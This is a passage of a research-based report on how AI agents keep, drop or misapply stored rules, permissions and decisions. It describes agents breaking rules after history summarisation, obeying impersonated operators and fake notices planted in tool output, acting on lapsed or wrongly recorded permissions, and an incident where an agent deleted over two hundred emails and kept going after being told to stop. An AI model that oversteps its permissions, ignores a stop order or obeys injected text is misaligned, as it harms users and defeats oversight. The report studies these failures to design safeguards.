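Checking the live system can't replace the note, because the system may no longer show past conditions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, tested agents on simulated phones where messages, files and plans changed or disappeared over more than a year. With a simple memory system, Qwen3.8-Max completed 56.3% of tasks when it could search both its memory and the phone's current records. It completed 29.2% without memory and 18.1% without the phone search. Without memory, it failed every task that needed records no longer on the phone.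 Similarly, a dashboard that keeps only 90 days of data can't show what the load was when the team chose PostgreSQL.

Some premises can't be checked with a query. "One system is simpler to run than two" is a judgement, and "late receipts are acceptable this year" is a priority that a manager may change without writing it down. A team can sometimes find a partial measure, such as the hours operations staff spend on each system. Otherwise, the agent has to ask someone with the authority to answer. Asking takes longer than running a query, so it makes sense mainly before expensive or irreversible actions.

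A certificate should still list these premises and mark them as untested. If it listed only the two queries, an agent that got two matches could easily conclude that the whole case for PostgreSQL still held, even if the manager had decided last week that receipts must never be late.

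## How readily should an agent drop an old decision, and who may drop it?

An agent can reopen a technical choice itself if the choice is part of its job and a check shows that the reasons for it no longer hold. It should stop using a permission that may have lapsed, and obey a restriction until someone with the authority to lift it does. This caution has drawbacks, because people take time to answer and may approve requests without reading them.

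### The case for keeping old decisions

Most recorded decisions in a well-run project are probably still sound, although most of the experiments in earlier sections test agents on decisions that ought to change, which makes persistence look like a fault. Each time an agent reopens a sound decision, it could get the answer wrong. If every session has a 5% chance of wrongly overturning the decision, it has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 sessions (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Moving a queue between PostgreSQL and Redis every few weeks would be worse than leaving it in either one.

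A rule may also guard against something the reader can't see. In 1929, the writer G. K. Chesterton described a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton advised finding out why somebody put it there first. Agents are often in the reformer's position, since about three-quarters of the instructions in Zarzycki's study gave no reason. Suppose the queue notes include "Don't run the clean-up job before 6 p.m." The server is idle at noon, so the rule looks pointless, but the finance team might export data from the same table every afternoon. Even when a note gives a reason, there may be others that nobody recorded.

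Chesterton's advice works better as a reason to investigate a rule before dropping it than as a strict requirement, which would preserve every rule whose author has left. An agent should investigate more thoroughly when the rule might prevent serious harm.

A false report that something has changed can also undo a sound decision. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on company rules that the agent's software kept permanently in the agent's context. Agents broke the rule in 2% of runs when a fake notice that it had ended was placed in a tool's output and then summarised. They broke it in 17% of runs when a recent message impersonated the operator. Labelling the rule as one that conversation couldn't override reduced that 17% to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real operator from an impostor when messages from both arrive as text, so genuine changes need a separate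 trusted channel.

An honest mistake can do the same damage, such as when a colleague writes "we're on Redis now" about a different project. An agent can doubt a note on slight evidence, because checking is usually easy, but it needs better evidence to reverse the decision.

### How rules disappear when the history is summarised

An agent can also drop a rule without deciding to. Each of the nine tasks in Chen's main experiment starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work follows, and then a request that would break the rule. In some conditions, a model summarises the history just before that request. A program checks the agent's final action, which the simulation never carries out. Seven models completed 1,323 runs across seven conditions, including these four:

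| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Rule stated, then history summarised | 30% |
| Same, with the rule copied back in afterwards | 0% |

Summarising therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's protection. The rate of rule-breaking ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but it depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

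Summarising raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Models already refuse to disclose a customer's social security number, so losing that rule in a summary changes little. But they don't know from training that this team keeps its queue in PostgreSQL, so they depend on the summary for that decision.

Chen deliberately forced very short summaries, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But violations reached 78% after four rounds of summarising.

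Copying the rule back in, which Chen calls constraint pinning, took only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. Pinning would preserve an outdated rule just as well as a valid one, so a pinned rule still needs an owner and a review date.

Something similar probably happened outside the laboratory in February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages and kept going after Yue told it to stop. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, report that it deleted over two hundred messages and attribute the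 failure to compaction. Compaction is the likely cause, though SmarterArticles reports only that the instruction "appears to have fallen out".

### Do prohibitions fade faster than other instructions?

A rule can also lose its influence while it is still in the context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model worked through a simulated debugging session under eight formatting rules, three about what to include and five about what to avoid. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a long incident report.

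Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation goes on but continue to follow requirements.

The data support a much narrower claim, because results for individual rules cover only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. When the other three broke prohibitions, most cases involved bullet points, which models tend to use in incident reports anyway. Bans on the word "however" and on the first person held in at least 90% of reports at every stage. Models also did badly on some requirements. Qwen 3.5, for example, left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports.

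A difference is still plausible because an incident number remains in the model's earlier replies and may act as a reminder, while obeying a ban leaves no such reminder. Gamage discusses this explanation but couldn't separate it from a general weakening of attention to old text. Either way, a monitor that checks only for required items could miss a broken prohibition.

### Who may change what

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, distinguishes the authority to decide under existing rules from the authority to change those rules. An agent may have the first without the second. For stored decisions, this suggests different treatment for different kinds of record:

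| Record | Example | Who may retire it | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical choice | Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL | The system's owner, or the agent if the owner has delegated the choice | Recheck the premises and propose a change |
| User preference | Send the weekly report as a table | The user | Follow a clear new request from that user |
| Permission | The agent may delete failed jobs during the March migration | Whoever granted it | Stop using it |
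| Safety rule | Never delete live data without a backup | Whoever is responsible for that risk | Report that its reason may be out of date |

The wording of a note doesn't always show what kind of decision it records. "Don't use Redis" might be an engineer's choice or a security team's ban, and an agent that mistakes a ban for a choice could overrule people it has no authority over.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Ding and colleagues tracked six properties of stored information across 435 works, and authority was the rarest, appearing in 72. They point out that a system can do very well on a preference-following benchmark with no way to revoke a preference that the user has withdrawn.

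### A lapsed approval and a lapsed prohibition

Suppose in March the operations lead allows an agent to delete failed jobs while the team moves to a new server. The move ends in April, but nobody withdraws the approval. In June, the agent finds thousands of failed jobs and a note that the operations lead approved deleting them. If the agent deletes them, it exceeds its authority, because the approval applied only during the move. Some of the jobs might be receipts that somebody meant to resend.

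Suppose instead that the note is a prohibition: "Don't delete failed jobs, because finance uses them to trace missing payments." In June, the agent learns that finance has a new tracing tool. The recorded reason no longer holds, but the support team may have started using the failed jobs too. With either note, the agent should leave the jobs alone and ask. If the rule is no longer needed, the table stays cluttered until somebody answers, whereas an agent that drops the rule on its own judgement removes a safeguard without anyone knowing.

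Memory systems can easily get permissions wrong. Cerruti and colleagues had seven models turn simulated company histories into memories, and two other models act on those memories. In one history, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. The purchasing software later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory records that listing as permission, and the agent orders refreshments.

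When the writing model updated structured records step by step, the resulting memories wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, depending on the field of work. Agents then carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory, agents did so in one of 390 trials. The acting models were following their records, so better judgement when acting would have helped little.

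| How the model wrote the structured memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Once, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| In steps, from the previous memory | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| In steps, with a rebuild from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Rebuilding used up to three times as much input text, and later updates could bring the errors back. Another safeguard kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorised ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the safeguard deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague.

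An agent's own activity can also be mistaken for permission. When Cerruti and colleagues added the agent's action logs to the history, the writing models created 171 permission records that cited only the added lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. A log entry such as "deleted failed jobs on 3 March" could similarly become a standing approval to delete failed jobs.

### Suspending freely, lifting only with approval

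One proposal is to let an agent give up authority by itself but not gain any. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, set out a version in which the user fixes a ceiling when granting a permission. The agent's active authority can shrink below the ceiling at any time. It can grow again only if conditions set in advance are met, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling:

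active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Moving from testing to deployment, for example, might suspend it even if the agent and its tools haven't changed.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if an independent monitor checks every protected action and correctly identifies its effects. They report no experiment. They warn that evidence the agent can produce itself doesn't strengthen the guarantee. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't treat its own note that finance no longer needs the jobs as a reason to lift a ban.

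*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, would give each delegated permission an expiry date and a revocation status. High-risk permissions would expire quickly, and the system would check them in real time before use. In the June example, the approval would have ended when the migration ended.

The main drawback of requiring a person's approval is delay. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. Frequent requests also lead to what Zhang and Zhang call consent fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests, so a person's approval is not always the safer option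 for routine actions. But the automated check judges actions under existing rules, so it doesn't determine who may retire a rule. Anthropic also warns that compaction can remove a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and recommends a configured rule for a lasting guarantee.

As with rechecking a premise, the value of waiting depends on the possible harm. If the agent is 95% sure that a restriction no longer serves any purpose, waiting an hour is worthwhile only if wrongly lifting the restriction would lose more than 1,200 minutes.

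For minor restrictions, the owner can avoid the delay by stating in advance when the agent may lift them. The ban on deleting failed jobs could end "once finance has used the new tracing tool for a month and confirmed that it works". The owner has then already authorized the change, and the agent only has to check the condition. For other restrictions, the agent can group its questions and work on something else while it waits for answers.

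The proposal also assumes that doing less is safe, which isn't always true. If permission to move jobs expires halfway through a migration, stopping immediately could leave the same jobs in two queues and send customers two receipts. A freeze on new releases could block an urgent security fix. Records of such permissions and freezes should include a safe stopping point and name someone who can answer quickly.

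### What a record needs before somebody can retire it

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and the table applies them to the ban on deleting failed jobs.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did somebody propose? | Finance asked for a ban on deleting failed jobs. |
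| Why wasn't the matter already settled? | The jobs clutter the table, but finance uses them. |
| What evidence was there? | Three missing payments that finance traced in January |
| Who decided? | The operations lead |
| Under what rule? | Keep any data that another team needs to trace payments. |
| What is the result, and where and for how long does it apply? | No deletion from the live queue, with a review in July |
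| What does it not establish? | That test queues need the same rule |
| What must stay true? | Finance has no other way to trace payments. |
| Can somebody repeat the reasoning? | Yes, except for the lead's judgement about clutter |
| How can somebody challenge it? | Write to the operations lead. The ban stays in force meanwhile. |

An agent can use the entry on what must stay true to recognise that the ban may have lapsed, and the entries on who decided and how to object to see where to raise the matter. Whether a decision stays in force during a challenge should depend on the kind of decision. In one of Brandes's invented examples, a company has permission to publish an image but stops publishing it while a rights holder's challenge is open. A ban, however, should normally stay in force during a challenge.

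Even formal records often lack this information. Brandes compared the ten questions with the format that online platforms use to report content restrictions to a European Union database. The format fully covered four questions and partly covered two. It had no place to record why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to challenge it. Only two of 25 real reports addressed any of these four questions in free text. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

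Nobody has shown that fuller records lead to better decisions, and a false record can contain answers to all ten questions. Before an agent acts on a note that the operations lead has lifted the ban, it needs confirmation from the lead or from a system that the agent can't edit.

### Showing people which memories are in use

People can correct an outdated assumption only if they know the agent is using it. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, the information that guides an agent's behaviour. It describes a failure called silent contextual misalignment, where outdated, uncertain or wrongly applied information guides an action without the user seeing it. It proposes letting users inspect and correct the operative context.

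Before building a feature on the queue, for instance, the agent could display, "I'm assuming PostgreSQL can handle the load, which was last measured eight months ago." A developer who has seen the dashboard could correct the assumption in seconds.

Developers seem to want something like this. In interviews for *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing an agent's memory jointly with its user, 12 participants wanted to view and edit the memory the agent was using. But none of the participants maintained the memory continuously, and ten described copying old context documents into new projects with little revision. A short list of assumptions shown before an important action is therefore more likely to get attention than a page of every stored note.

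Deciding which memories belong on that list is difficult. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that personal memories affected unrelated tasks. In its tests of whether agents tell users what they want to hear, the average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Listing only the memories that look relevant would therefore miss some that influence the answer, but listing everything the model read would include many that don't. The agent's own account of what influenced it may also be wrong.

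Repeating the request without a given note would show more directly whether the note changes the proposed action, but doing this for every note would be slow. *Operative Contexts* suggests testing whether an agent applies memories only where they belong, preserves uncertainty and handles conflicts. Until such tests can reliably identify which memories influence an action, an agent could at least list any permission it is about to use, who granted it and when it expires.
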